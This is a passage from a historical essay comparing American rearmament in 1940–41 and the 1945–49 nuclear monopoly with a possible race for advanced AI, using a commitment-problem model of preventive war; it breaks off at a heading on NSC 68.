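The American government took about five years to recognise the danger if one counts from 1935, when German rearmament became public, or six days if one counts from 10 May 1940. After the Munich crisis of 1938, President Franklin Roosevelt pressed for thousands more military aircraft, and Congress gave him part of what he wanted. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *FDR's Fifty Thousand Airplanes* (2009) counts only 1,200 bombers and fighters in the Army Air Corps in 1939, many of them obsolete.

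On 14 May, the day after the Germans reached the far bank of the Meuse, Roosevelt told reporters that he would send Congress a defence message as soon as he had the figures (Roosevelt, *Press Conference*, 1940). Two days later he asked Congress for $896 million at once, including $546 million for the army and $250 million for the navy and marines, and for authority to sign contracts worth another $286 million (Roosevelt, *Address Delivered by President Roosevelt to the Congress, May 16, 1940*, 1940). He wanted to buy immediately the equipment the army had planned to acquire over three or four years. He also called for industry to be able to build 50,000 planes a year, a figure he chose to signal effort, since the armed forces had no plan for so many.

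Congress added the money to the annual army and navy bills it was already considering, and Roosevelt signed them on 11 and 13 June. The request took four weeks to become law, whereas a similar request from today's Pentagon would take two years or more by the ordinary route.

The requests grew as France collapsed. In his *Message to Congress on Appropriations for National Defense* of 31 May, Roosevelt (1940) asked for over a billion dollars more and the power to call the National Guard, the states' part-time soldiers, into active service. He cited the "almost incredible events of the past two weeks" as the reason for enlarging the programme again. *Huge Defence Bill*, a newspaper report sent from Washington on 30 May, put the whole programme for the coming fiscal year at £1,100 million, about $4.4 billion at the exchange rate of the time. On 10 July, in another message of the same title, Roosevelt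 (1940) asked for about $4.8 billion, which he called an "extraordinary estimate", and Congress took two months to approve the request.

Between May and October 1940, Congress gave the army more than $8 billion, more than the army had received in the previous twenty years. By June 1941, according to the newspaper report *Preparations in America*, the defence programme had reached £10,000 million, or roughly $40 billion. Much of that was for weapons that nobody had started to build.

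Roosevelt made these decisions in an election year, and from July he was running for an unprecedented third term. Isolationists in both parties wanted to keep the country out of Europe's wars, but many of them favoured strong defences at home. The easiest measures to pass were therefore those that seemed likely to keep the war away from the United States.

| Step | Proposed | Completed | Days | Final House vote |
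|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Ocean Navy Act | 17 June 1940 | 19 July 1940 | 32 | 316–0 |
| Destroyers for bases | 15 May 1940 | 2 September 1940 | 110 | None |
| Conscription | 20 June 1940 | 16 September 1940 | 88 | 232–124 |
| Lend-Lease | 10 January 1941 | 11 March 1941 | 60 | 317–71 |
| Extension of the draft | 21 July 1941 | 18 August 1941 | 28 | 203–202 |

The Two-Ocean Navy Act was the largest of these measures in 1940. The United States had a fleet big enough for only one ocean. It kept that fleet mainly in the Pacific to deter Japan and had relied on the British and French navies in the Atlantic. In the week that France asked for terms, Admiral Harold Stark, the chief of naval operations, proposed enlarging the fleet by about 70%. The House debated the programme, which would cost about $8.5 billion, for less than an hour and passed it with no votes against. Isolationists could readily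 support it because a large navy would help keep an enemy away from America's shores.

Conscription was much harder, because an army of conscripts might end up in France, as it had in 1918. A group of private citizens drafted the bill, and a Democratic senator and a Republican congressman introduced it. Roosevelt kept his distance until 2 August, when he endorsed it. His Republican opponent, Wendell Willkie, endorsed it two weeks later, which made supporting it much less risky for both parties. By then most of the public already favoured conscription. In one national survey that summer, 71% supported immediate compulsory military training, and 67% thought a German and Italian victory would endanger the United States.

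Opponents still won important limits. Draftees would serve only 12 months and could not serve outside the Western Hemisphere, except in American possessions. The House voted to postpone the draft for 60 days, until after the election, but negotiators from the two chambers dropped the delay. Roosevelt held the first draft lottery on 29 October, a week before the election, and the next evening promised parents that their sons would not fight in "foreign wars".

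### Destroyers for bases

On 15 May, in his first week as prime minister, Churchill asked Roosevelt to lend Britain 40 or 50 old American destroyers. Britain needed escorts to protect its merchant ships and to guard against invasion. Roosevelt replied that he would need the consent of Congress and that this was the wrong moment to ask for it. Congress was indeed reluctant, and in late June it forbade the transfer of any naval equipment unless the chief of naval operations certified that it was not essential to American defence. Senator David Walsh, an isolationist who chaired the naval committee, wrote that condition.

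As late as 2 August, Roosevelt and his cabinet thought they needed a new law to send Britain destroyers, and an isolationist minority in the Senate could have delayed one for weeks. Then four prominent lawyers, including the future secretary of state Dean Acheson, argued in a letter to the *New York Times* that existing law was enough. Roosevelt also found a trade he could defend as a bargain. Britain would get 50 destroyers, and the United States would get 99-year leases on sites for naval and air bases in eight British territories, from Newfoundland to British Guiana.

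Roosevelt made the trade by executive agreement, which a president can make with another government without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs. In a legal opinion dated 27 August, Attorney General Robert Jackson concluded that an executive agreement was enough to acquire the bases because the United States was making no promises about the future. It would hand over the ships, receive the leases and owe nothing further, and Congress could decide later whether to spend money on building there.

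The ships themselves were the bigger problem. Jackson argued that older laws recognised the president's power to dispose of naval vessels, and that Walsh's condition allowed Admiral Stark to consider what the country received in return. Stark had recently told Congress that the old destroyers were still valuable, but on Jackson's reading he could honestly certify that the navy could spare them if the bases would add more to American security than they did.

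That left a 1917 law that barred anyone from sending a warship to a country at war if it had been built or armed for that purpose. The navy had built the destroyers for its own use two decades earlier, so Jackson decided the law did not apply to them. By the same reasoning, he ruled out transferring some new torpedo boats that were still under construction.

The two governments exchanged notes on 2 September, and Roosevelt informed Congress the next day. Polls had found that about 60% of Americans approved of transferring the destroyers to Britain. Willkie had let Roosevelt know that he would not campaign against the transfer, but he called the way it was done the most arbitrary act of any president. Edward Corwin, a leading constitutional scholar, thought Jackson's reasoning would allow a president to do almost anything in foreign affairs.

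Corwin's objection is strong. The condition about essential equipment was only two months old, and its author plainly meant it to stop such deals. Jackson left the condition in force but let an admiral who worked for the president satisfy it.

Although Roosevelt bypassed Congress, the destroyers-for-bases exchange took 110 days, longer than any of the steps that went to a vote. For most of the summer, he believed he needed Congress's approval and doubted he would get it. Once Attorney General Jackson advised him that he could act alone, he finished within a week. The first destroyers changed hands at Halifax a few days later, but many needed repairs, and only a handful were in service with the British navy at the end of the year.

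### Lend-Lease and the one-vote majority

By late 1940 Britain was running out of dollars. American law allowed it to buy weapons only for cash, and officials in both countries had seen the shortage coming months ahead. Roosevelt took no public action until he had won the election on 5 November. In December he proposed to lend or lease the weapons instead, comparing this to lending a garden hose to a neighbour whose house was on fire.

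In May 1940, roughly a third of Americans polled by Gallup said it was more important to help Britain win, even at the risk of getting into the war, than to stay out. By the end of the year, about 60% said so.

The Lend-Lease bill reached Congress in January 1941. The America First Committee, the main isolationist organisation, campaigned hard against it, and the bill's opponents in the Senate warned that it would lead to war and give Roosevelt the powers of a dictator. The House first passed it by 260 votes to 165, with most Republicans against, and the Senate by 60 to 31. To win over doubters, Congress added a time limit and required regular reports. Two weeks after Roosevelt signed it, Congress voted $7 billion to pay for it. The bill became law in sixty days, which was quick for so large a change in policy, but it could have come months earlier without the 1940 election.

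The draft nearly lapsed in the summer of 1941. The first conscripts were due to go home that autumn, and General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, warned that losing them would break up the units he had spent a year training. But members of Congress had promised the men and their parents that they would serve for a year. Germany had also invaded the Soviet Union in June, which made an attack on America look less likely. Polls found that only about half the public favoured keeping draftees longer. On 12 August the House agreed to an extra 18 months by 203 votes to 202, with 21 Republicans in favour and 65 Democrats against.

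Regulars and volunteers on longer contracts would have stayed in the army even if the extension had failed, and Congress might well have passed a shorter one before the autumn, so it goes a little too far to call this the vote that saved the army, as people often do. But it does show how much support Roosevelt had lost for compulsory service fifteen months after the attack on France, even though the threat remained. German troops held more of Europe than they had the previous summer, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor less than four months later.

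### From money to weapons

The army grew fastest, from about 270,000 soldiers in June 1940 to almost 1.5 million a year later. Equipment lagged well behind. In the big manoeuvres of 1941, some units used trucks with the word "tank" painted on the side, and men trained with wooden guns. The troop total therefore included many soldiers who were not yet ready to fight a German division.

American factories built about 2,100 military aircraft in 1939, 6,000 in 1940, 19,400 in 1941, 47,800 in 1942 and 85,900 in 1943. Output first reached a rate of 50,000 a year in the second half of 1942, more than two years after Roosevelt's speech. This was fast for an industry that had to build new plants and train most of its workers, but too slow for countries that needed the planes in 1940 or 1941.

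Ships took longest. The navy ordered carriers under the Two-Ocean Navy Act in September 1940. The first of them to enter service was the *Lexington*, in February 1943, 31 months after Roosevelt signed the act. The battleship *Missouri*, which the navy had ordered a month before the act became law, entered service in June 1944. The navy never finished any of the seven battleships that Congress authorised in the act, because it came to need carriers and escorts more.

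The American response took 33 months, counting from the attack on France until the *Lexington* entered service. Recognition took six days, the decision about nine weeks and implementation 31 months. If Roosevelt and Congress had decided twice as fast, the ship would have entered service only a month earlier.

War came after 19 months, when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. The navy had not yet received any of the carriers or battleships it had ordered in the summer of 1940, and it fought the battles of 1942 largely with ships from earlier programmes. It lost four large carriers that year, which left only two in the Pacific. The United States could survive the delay because Japan was in no position to invade it.

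### What bought the time

Roosevelt had told Congress in May that oceans no longer gave much protection. He listed flying times of four hours from Greenland to Newfoundland, seven from the Cape Verde Islands to Brazil, and less than three from Bermuda to the American coast. These times applied only if Germany had already seized the islands. In 1940 Germany had no bomber that could attack the United States from Europe and return, and its navy could not have carried an army across the Atlantic. France, by contrast, shared a land border with Germany and ran out of time to respond within days.

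The Atlantic protected the United States much better while Britain held the other side. If Britain had made peace in the summer of 1940, Germany might have gained control of the British fleet, or at least been free to build its own in shipyards across the continent. British ministers discussed asking about peace terms in late May, but decided to fight on. Some of Roosevelt's advisers doubted that Britain could. In late June Marshall and Stark urged him not to promise Britain more weapons that America might soon need itself.

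Roosevelt sent Britain weapons anyway. In June the army declared half a million old rifles and 900 field guns surplus and sold them to a steel company, which resold them to Britain the same day. They began to arrive within weeks. This was the quickest material help of the whole period because the weapons already existed and sending them required no new vote in Congress. It was also a gamble, since the United States could not have replaced the weapons quickly if Britain had lost.

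Foreign orders had given American industry a head start as well. Roosevelt told Congress that capacity for building warplanes had more than doubled in a year, from about 6,000 planes annually, mostly because of orders from abroad. Actual output in 1940 was only half the capacity he claimed, but the factory space, machine tools and trained workers did exist, and French and British money had paid for a good part of them. When France asked for an armistice, British officials in New York took over all its contracts overnight, so the production lines kept moving.

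Roosevelt asked Congress not to hold back planes that foreign buyers had ordered, saying it would be "extremely short-sighted" to do so. He was right, because although exports left American squadrons with fewer planes in 1940, they kept Britain in the war and let manufacturers expand before the army had the money to pay them. Output could hardly have tripled in 1941 without that earlier expansion.

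Lend-Lease contributed less to British survival in its first year than its fame suggests. In 1941 it supplied only a few per cent of the munitions that Britain and its empire received, and most American weapons still came from orders Britain had paid for. Its main early effect was to let Britain keep placing orders for 1942 and later.

### Joining the winner

Weaker or more ambitious governments could respond faster by joining the stronger side instead of balancing against it, which political scientists call bandwagoning. Italy declared war on France and Britain on 10 June, a month after the German attack. Its generals had warned Benito Mussolini that the army was not ready, but he expected the war to end within weeks and wanted a seat at the peace conference. Romania had relied on a British and French guarantee of its independence. It renounced the guarantee on 1 July and turned to Germany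 for protection, then joined Germany's alliance in November.

Japan used France's defeat to gain ground in Asia. In July it pressed Britain into closing the main supply road to China for three months. In September it sent troops into northern French Indochina and, on the 27th, signed a pact with Germany and Italy. The Soviet Union, which had a non-aggression treaty with Germany, both profited from the German victory and prepared for the danger it created. Within seven weeks of the attack on France, the Soviet Union had occupied the Baltic states, taken Bessarabia from Romania, lengthened the working week and made it a crime for workers to leave their jobs without permission. Germany still invaded the Soviet Union a year later.

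These governments could move quickly because seizing territory from a weakened neighbour or signing a treaty takes much less time than building a fleet, and none of them needed an elected opposition to agree. But joining the winner did not make them much safer. Romania lost about a third of its territory in the summer of 1940, much of it through a settlement that Germany and Italy imposed while Romania was seeking their protection. Italy and Romania both later changed sides after disastrous losses.

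The American build-up also gave Japan a reason to hurry. Japanese naval planners estimated in 1941 that their fleet was about 70% as strong as the American one, and that this would fall to about half by 1943 and about 30% by 1944 as the new ships came into service. The American, British and Dutch embargo that cut off most of Japan's oil in the summer of 1941 did more than the build-up to bring on the attack that December. But Japan's admirals could tell from the Two-Ocean Navy Act roughly when their best chance would end, years before the new ships could fight.

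## The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 and used another to destroy Hiroshima three weeks later. This power shift came with no public warning, unlike the naval build-up that Japan had watched. The American monopoly lasted just over 49 months, until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949. Britain, which had helped to build the American bomb, did not test one until 1952.

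### The Soviet programme

Soviet leaders had known about the American project for years. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Joseph Stalin that they must be working on it in secret. Soviet spies confirmed this. The government opened a small laboratory under the physicist Igor Kurchatov in 1943, but gave it few resources during the war with Germany. Medvedev's *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag* reports that Kurchatov wanted 200 tonnes of uranium metal and started with 700 grams of powder. At the end of 1944, only about 500 people worked in the whole Soviet uranium industry.

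Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin gave the Soviet bomb project almost unlimited powers. A decree issued by the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) on 20 August put a Special Committee in charge of everything from uranium mines to the bomb itself. Its chairman was Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, who also took over atomic espionage. The committee had its own staff and bank account, and it told the state planners how much money, labour and material to set aside. No other organisation could interfere with its enterprises, or ask what they were doing, without special permission, which left Stalin as the only person who could block the programme.

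In June 1946 the Soviet government ordered the designers to have a plutonium bomb ready for testing by 1 January 1948. The deadline was more realistic than it may seem, because spies, above all the German-born physicist Klaus Fuchs, had supplied descriptions of the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki, and the project's leaders decided to copy it as closely as they could. Goncharov, Komov and Stepanov, in *The Russian Nuclear Declassification Project*, add that the bomb laboratory could put up buildings without approved plans or cost estimates. The designers still had to check the stolen information with their own experiments, and they tested the bomb 20 months late.

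Obtaining uranium and producing plutonium caused most of the delay. Kurchatov's experimental reactor started in December 1946, and the first reactor large enough to make plutonium for a bomb started in June 1948, at a secret site in the Urals called Chelyabinsk-40. Most of its uranium came from captured German stock or from mines in Czechoslovakia and East Germany. In a briefing book for the National Security Archive, Burr (2009) estimates that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two, so without it their first test would probably have come in 1950 or 1951.

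Prisoners did much of the mining and building. Medvedev counts 20,376 prisoners at Chelyabinsk-40 at the end of 1947 and more than 10,000 at the bomb laboratory. Nearly 50,000 German prisoners of war worked in the mines outside the Soviet Union. When the Soviet prisoners' sentences ended, the secret police exiled many of them to the far east to keep them from telling anyone what they had built.

In January 1949 corroded tubes forced the production reactor to shut down. Emptying it safely would have damaged many of the uranium blocks, and there was not enough fresh uranium to replace them. Beria and the project's managers chose to save the uranium, so over 39 days workers, including thousands of prisoners, removed and sorted 39,000 highly radioactive blocks by hand. Kurchatov joined them and damaged his health. Medvedev believes this accident harmed more people than the one at Chernobyl in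 1986, but this is a guess, because nobody measured the prisoners' doses or recorded what became of them.

Soviet recognition and decision together took 14 days from Hiroshima, and implementation took 48 months. The 48 months understate the time the Soviet Union needed, because they end with its first successful test, before it had an arsenal. According to Burr, it had only a handful of deliverable bombs by the end of 1951 and began making them in quantity in 1953.

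The Soviet Union could bluff much sooner than it could build a bomb. In November 1947, almost two years before the first Soviet test, the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, announced that the secret of the atomic bomb had long ceased to exist. After the test, the Soviet government kept quiet. Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, attributes both choices to fear of an American attack. A false claim might deter an attack, while news of a first bomb might provoke one before the Soviet Union had more bombs to retaliate with.

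### What American forecasters expected

American predictions of the first Soviet bomb ranged from two years to never. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the American project, gave Congress and the War Department several estimates over three months in 1945. Scientists who had worked on the project generally expected the bomb sooner than he did. From 1946 the official forecasts came from the Office of Reports and Estimates, which soon became part of the new Central Intelligence Agency (CIA).

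| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Soviet bomb expected |
|---|---|---|
| September 1945 | Groves | 1952 to 1955, at a normal peacetime pace |
| October 1945 | Leo Szilard, physicist | About 1951 |
| November 1945 | Groves | 1960 to 1965, if done in complete secrecy |
| 1946 | Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | About 1951 |
| October 1946 | Office of Reports and Estimates | 1950 to 1953 |
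| December 1947 | CIA | Probably not before 1953 |
| July 1948 | CIA | Most likely mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |
| 24 August 1949 | CIA | Most likely mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |

The last of these reports appeared five days before the test. Steury (2005) remarks in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that the analysts' answers became more precise and less accurate as they worked on the question. The CIA's director later told Congress that the error was only a few months, which is true of the earliest date the agency thought possible. Its most likely date was wrong by almost four years, nearly the whole length of the monopoly.

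The main mistake was to underestimate the Soviet Union's uranium supply. Groves had quietly bought up 97% of the world's known supply, and prewar surveys showed little good ore in the Soviet Union. But prospectors had looked for uranium in few places, because it had few uses before the war. Soviet geologists found more, and Soviet mines could use ore that Western experts had discounted as too poor.

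Good evidence contradicted the surveys. Early in 1947, a source inside a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was making 30 tons of distilled calcium a month. American factories made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure was useful for extracting uranium metal, and 30 tons was enough to produce up to 60 tons of metal a month. The analysts concluded that two large plutonium reactors seemed to be under construction, but set the idea aside because they believed the Soviet Union lacked enough ore. They still calculated a worst case, in which the Soviet Union would have a single bomb in January 1950. It tested its first bomb four months before that date.

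Gordin finds that people with more access to secrets tended to make less accurate forecasts of the Soviet bomb. Groves was right about how hard the industrial work was and how little uranium was left for anyone else, but he did not allow for a ruler who could make a ruined country bear the burden. The physicists came closer, partly because they thought less about the industrial problems. Many forecasters also kept saying "five years" as time passed, without making clear whether they meant a working reactor, a first test or a usable stockpile.

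American leaders expected their monopoly to last until about 1953, which weakened any case for drastic action in 1947 or 1948. Better forecasts might have made them more anxious.

### The British decision

British scientists had concluded in 1941 that an atomic bomb was feasible, and the British government moved the work to the United States because it could not afford the project in wartime. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill secretly agreed to continue full collaboration after the war. Few members of Congress knew of the agreement. In August 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which banned sharing nuclear information with any other country, including Britain.

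The new prime minister, Clement Attlee, had already told a small committee of ministers on 28 August 1945 that the answer to an atomic bomb on London was an atomic bomb on another great city. In December the committee approved a reactor at Windscale, in north-west England, to make plutonium. Ministers therefore started one of the slowest parts of the work more than a year before they formally decided to build a weapon.

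The British government almost stopped at the next request for money. In October 1946 the chancellor of the exchequer, Hugh Dalton, and the trade minister, Stafford Cripps, argued that a country struggling to recover from the war could not spare £30–40 million for a plant to enrich uranium. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, replied that Britain needed a bomb with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it", and got his way. Attlee then set up another committee, which met once, on 8 January 1947, and authorised work on atomic weapons. The British Academy's *Chronology* says Attlee and five other ministers took the decision, and does not list Dalton or Cripps among them. Attlee had not invited the two men, who might have blocked the work, and the UK Government's *What's the Context?* (2022), by an official historian, calls the absence of the spending ministers no coincidence.

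Parliament found out sixteen months later, on 12 May 1948, when a Labour member asked whether work on modern weapons was going well. The defence minister, A. V. Alexander, said that Britain was developing all types, "including atomic weapons", but refused to give details, as Hansard's *HC Deb 12 May 1948 vol 450 c2117* (1948) records. Attlee's governments also hid the cost from Parliament, and Churchill learned how only after he returned to office in 1951.

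Secrecy made the decision in January 1947 very quick, but it did not speed up the work that followed. William Penney, the physicist the government wanted to lead it, did not hear of the decision until May, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, and began to assemble a team in June. The first Windscale reactor started in October 1950, and Britain tested its bomb off the coast of Australia on 3 October 1952. The air force received its first bomb in November 1953, before it had the jet bombers meant to carry it.

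Britain's decision to build an atomic bomb came 17 months after Hiroshima, and the test came 69 months after the decision. If Attlee had spent another six months on an open debate, and all work had stopped in the meantime, the test would have slipped to the spring of 1953. He would probably have won the debate, since nobody in the House objected when Churchill, as leader of the opposition, said in November 1945 that he took it as agreed that Britain should make atomic bombs. By avoiding the debate, Attlee mainly saved himself an argument with the Treasury, and voters lost the chance to weigh the bomb against housing, food and other things in short supply.

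The Soviet Union took 21 months less than Britain to go from deciding to build a bomb to testing one, despite starting with a wrecked economy. Britain had the experience of a team of its scientists who had worked at the American bomb laboratory. One of them, Fuchs, then worked in the British nuclear programme until his arrest in 1950, and so contributed to all three countries' bombs. But no British government could have given the project first claim on every factory or staffed it with prisoners, as the Soviet government did.

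The United States resumed nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1958, twelve years after the McMahon Act ended it. By then Britain had already tested a hydrogen bomb, so withholding information could no longer prevent it from building one.

### Why the monopoly brought so little

For most of the monopoly the United States had very few bombs. The American energy department, DOE (1993), kept the numbers secret for more than forty years:

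| Year | Bombs built | Bombs in the stockpile |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 |
| 1946 | 7 | 9 |
| 1947 | 4 | 13 |
| 1948 | 43 | 50 |
| 1949 | 123 | 170 |
| 1950 | 264 | 299 |

Older estimates of the American arsenal were much higher. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives 32 for 1947 and 110 for 1948, more than double the official counts. Since historians were still this far off decades later, Stalin is very unlikely to have known how weak the arsenal was.

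Early in 1947 the stockpile consisted of parts, with no fully assembled bombs. The reactors that made the plutonium had problems, and many of the people who knew how to build bombs had left. When officials told President Harry Truman, he "looked grim and gray", one of those present recalled (*The Sandia Pioneers*, American Diplomacy, 2002). Military planners thought a war against the Soviet Union would take about 400 bombs. The stockpile grew quickly only after tests in the spring of 1948 proved designs that used material more efficiently, and production moved from the laboratory to an assembly line.

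The rest of the armed forces shrank while the bomb programme recovered. American voters wanted the troops home, and the number in uniform fell from about 12 million in mid-1945 to 1.6 million two years later. Truman wanted a balanced budget, so for fiscal 1950 he limited the services to about $14.4 billion, roughly half of what they had first requested.

It was also unclear whether atomic bombs would win a war. In May 1949 a committee of senior officers under General Hubert Harmon studied the air force's plan to attack 70 Soviet cities. The committee expected the bombing to destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry and kill as many as 2.7 million people, if every bomber got through. But it did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender, or the raids to stop Soviet troops from advancing into western Europe. The Soviet army gave Stalin a deterrent before he had the bomb, because the United States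 could not attack Soviet cities without risking its allies' cities.

Truman also found the weapon horrifying. After Nagasaki he ordered that nobody use another bomb without his permission, and in 1948 he refused to hand the stockpile over to the military, telling his advisers that it was a weapon for killing women and children. But he hoped it would frighten others. That May, after hearing how well the latest tests had gone, he wished that "Stalin and his boys" could see one, according to a CrimeReads account drawn from the diary of David Lilienthal, who ran the atomic programme. Truman's scruples seem real, although with 13 bombs and a small army he gave up little by acting on them. He faced a harder test in Korea after 1950, when he had several hundred bombs.

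The monopoly did not give the United States its way in diplomacy either. In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut off the land routes to West Berlin. Truman supplied the city by air and sent bombers to Britain as a warning, though they could not carry atomic bombs. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* calls relying on the monopoly a futile strategy. That may go too far, since Soviet forces never tried to shoot down the supply planes, and nobody knows what Stalin might have risked against an opponent without the bomb.

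### The argument for preventive war

Preventive action means using force, sabotage or coercion now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Groves raised the idea in January 1946, when he wrote that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before it got far enough to be a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the West to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. In April 1948 Churchill, still in opposition, told the American ambassador in London that the time had come to order Soviet forces out of Berlin and eastern Germany, and to raze Soviet cities if they refused. All three feared that the West would otherwise have to face the same opponent once it had its own bombs.

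Opponents answered that an unprovoked attack would be a crime and would lose the United States its allies. Bombing also could only have delayed a Soviet weapon, because the scientists and most of the knowledge would have survived. To prevent one permanently, the United States would have had to occupy the largest country in the world or keep bombing it every few years.

Talk of preventive war was loudest after the monopoly ended. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly proposed starting a war to compel peace. Truman rebuked him and a week later told the country that preventive war was a weapon of dictators. As late as 1954, Britain's military chiefs warned ministers that the United States might start a "forestalling" war against the Soviet Union.

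This timing makes sense given the stockpile. In 1947 the United States had 13 bombs and expected several more years of monopoly, so it could gain by waiting. By the end of 1950 it had 299, while the Soviet Union had only a few and could not easily drop them on America. The American military advantage was larger than during most of the monopoly, but Americans could now see it ending.

### A condition for war

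War destroys lives and property, so two rational governments should both prefer to divide whatever they are quarrelling over roughly in line with their strength. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* starts from the question James Fearon posed in 1995, which is why they sometimes fight anyway. One of Fearon's answers was that states may be unable to trust each other's promises, which political scientists call a commitment problem. A state that is about to become stronger can promise not to demand more later, but nobody can make it keep its word. Robert Powell later showed that large and rapid shifts in power can cause war in this way even if both governments know exactly how strong the other is.

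A simple version uses four numbers. Everything in dispute, now and in the future, is worth 1 in total to the state that expects to decline. Its chance of winning a war is p today and will be p − s after the shift, and a war would do it harm worth c. The discount factor, δ, is the fraction of the total value that the state places on the time after the shift. It is close to 1 if the state is patient or the shift is near.

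If the declining state fights now, it can expect p − c. If it waits, the best it can hope for is that its rival gives it everything until the shift, which is worth 1 − δ. After that it gets a share in line with its reduced strength, worth δ(p − s). It therefore does better by fighting if

p − c > (1 − δ) + δ(p − s)

which rearranges to

δs > c + (1 − δ)(1 − p)

The left side is the loss from the coming shift, and the right side adds the losses from fighting to the most the rival could concede in the meantime. War becomes more tempting as the shift gets larger or closer, and less tempting as the losses from fighting grow.

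Suppose the declining state has an 80% chance of winning now and expects this to fall to 50%, so that s is 0.3. If it would suffer war losses worth 0.2 and δ is 0.9, fighting is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Waiting is worth at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, so the state attacks. If the losses rose to 0.3, fighting would be worth 0.5, and the state would wait.

A peaceful deal could have left both states better off than war. The rising state could permanently offer its rival 0.65 and keep 0.35, whereas war would leave it with at most 0.2, even before subtracting its losses. But the rival would know that the rising state, once strong enough to claim half, would have no reason to settle for 0.35.

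The model helps explain why the United States did not attack, although it leaves out morality, domestic politics and uncertainty about all four numbers. The United States had so few bombs that p was lower than the word "monopoly" suggests, and c included the probable loss of much of western Europe. American intelligence also expected the shift several years later than it came, which made δ smaller. Truman could have rejected preventive war on this calculation even without his moral objections.

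### Which side has the motive in an AI race

In the 1940s the leader, the United States, had the motive for preventive war because it was about to lose its nuclear monopoly. If an AI lead is about to grow, the follower has the motive instead. The leader can wait because it gets stronger every month, but the follower may never again be in as good a position to fight. The same inequality applies, with p now the follower's chance of winning.

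The losses expected from open war would usually deter a follower from attacking a nuclear-armed leader. The left side of the inequality can never be more than 1, so if the losses would equal the value of everything in dispute, no shift is large enough to justify war. A government might still choose war if it thought its survival as an independent state was at stake. It would also be more tempted by options that risked smaller losses, such as sabotaging the leader's AI projects.

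Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, think it unlikely that states would go to war over AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks. They consider a war to preserve a monopoly on such AI less unlikely than a war to prevent one. A leader weighing a war to preserve its monopoly would be in the position of the United States in the 1940s. The two motives could well arise at different times. A follower has most reason to attack before the leader pulls away, when it can only guess how large the shift in power will be. The leader's strongest reason to attack would come later, if its own progress is levelling off and a rival is about to catch up.

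Uncertainty makes both cases more dangerous. American aircraft picked up radioactive dust from the Soviet test within days, and Truman announced the test on 23 September 1949 with the agreement of the country's best scientists. AI research leaves no such trace. Delaney argues that states will find it harder to reach a bargain that reflects their real strength if they cannot judge each other's AI.

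### A lead that did not compound

The American nuclear monopoly differs most from an AI lead in how the lead grows. Having atomic bombs did not help American physicists design the next weapon. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb 49 months after the United States did. It tested a partly thermonuclear weapon within ten months of the first American hydrogen bomb test, and a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955, 37 months after that test. So the gap narrowed from one generation of weapons to the next, even while the American stockpile grew much faster than the Soviet one. If being ahead had doubled the pace of American weapons research, the United States would have made more than eight years of ordinary progress in the 49 months before the first Soviet test.

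The Soviet Union also did not have to catch up completely. A few bombs that could reach American or allied cities were enough to make attacking it very dangerous, however many the United States had. By contrast, a state that reached the leader's old level in AI might benefit much less, particularly in cyberspace, where the leader's newer systems could find weaknesses in that state's networks and repair those in the leader's own.

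Western governments controlled most of the known uranium ore and restricted exports of related equipment, and their analysts assumed these measures were working. The measures slowed the Soviet programme, but they also made the Americans too confident about how long their lead would last. Controls on advanced chips could mislead a government in the same way, which is probably the monopoly's most useful warning for a country leading in AI.

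Countries behind in AI should be wary of taking comfort from the four years the Soviet Union had to respond. It responded in time because the United States lacked both the means and the will to end the contest sooner. If the Soviet Union had had only the 26 months that rivals might have in a fast AI race, its time would have run out in October 1947, eight months before its first plutonium reactor started.

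## The United States after the Soviet bomb and Sputnik

President Truman announced the Soviet atomic test on 23 September 1949, and a week later he approved a cut in the military budget. By January 1951 Congress had voted the armed forces more than three times their original budget for that fiscal year. The United States responded faster to the Soviet satellite Sputnik, launched in October 1957. Within a year it had a new military research agency, a civilian space agency and a law to fund scientific education. It also began building missiles to catch up with the Soviet Union, which it wrongly believed was ahead.

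### A budget cut after the Soviet test

Defence spending was already high by peacetime standards. When the House passed a record $15.9 billion defence bill in 1949, George Mahon, the congressman in charge of it, admitted that he was guessing. Time quoted him as saying, "If war comes too soon we are appropriating too little," and he said they were appropriating too much if the danger was smaller than it looked.

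In the summer of 1949, Frank Pace, who ran the Bureau of the Budget, proposed cutting the defence budget for fiscal 1951, which would begin in July 1950, from $15 billion to $13 billion. The National Security Council (NSC), where President Truman met his senior foreign policy and defence officials, discussed the plan on 30 September. Edwin Nourse, Truman's chief economic adviser, told the meeting that large deficits in prosperous times were "no less a risk than our diplomatic or military risks", according to *Domestic Politics, International Pressure, and Policy Change* (Fordham, 1997). Truman sided with Pace and Nourse.

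Few of the people who favoured the cut thought the Soviet test had changed much. George Kennan, the diplomat who devised the policy of containing Soviet expansion, wrote that it added "no new fundamental element to the picture", since everyone had expected a Soviet bomb within a few years. The communist victory in China that autumn was no surprise either, because American intelligence had predicted it for two years. Truman's government took 25 days to confirm and announce that the Soviet Union had the bomb, but much longer to decide to spend more in response.

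### What NSC 68 argued

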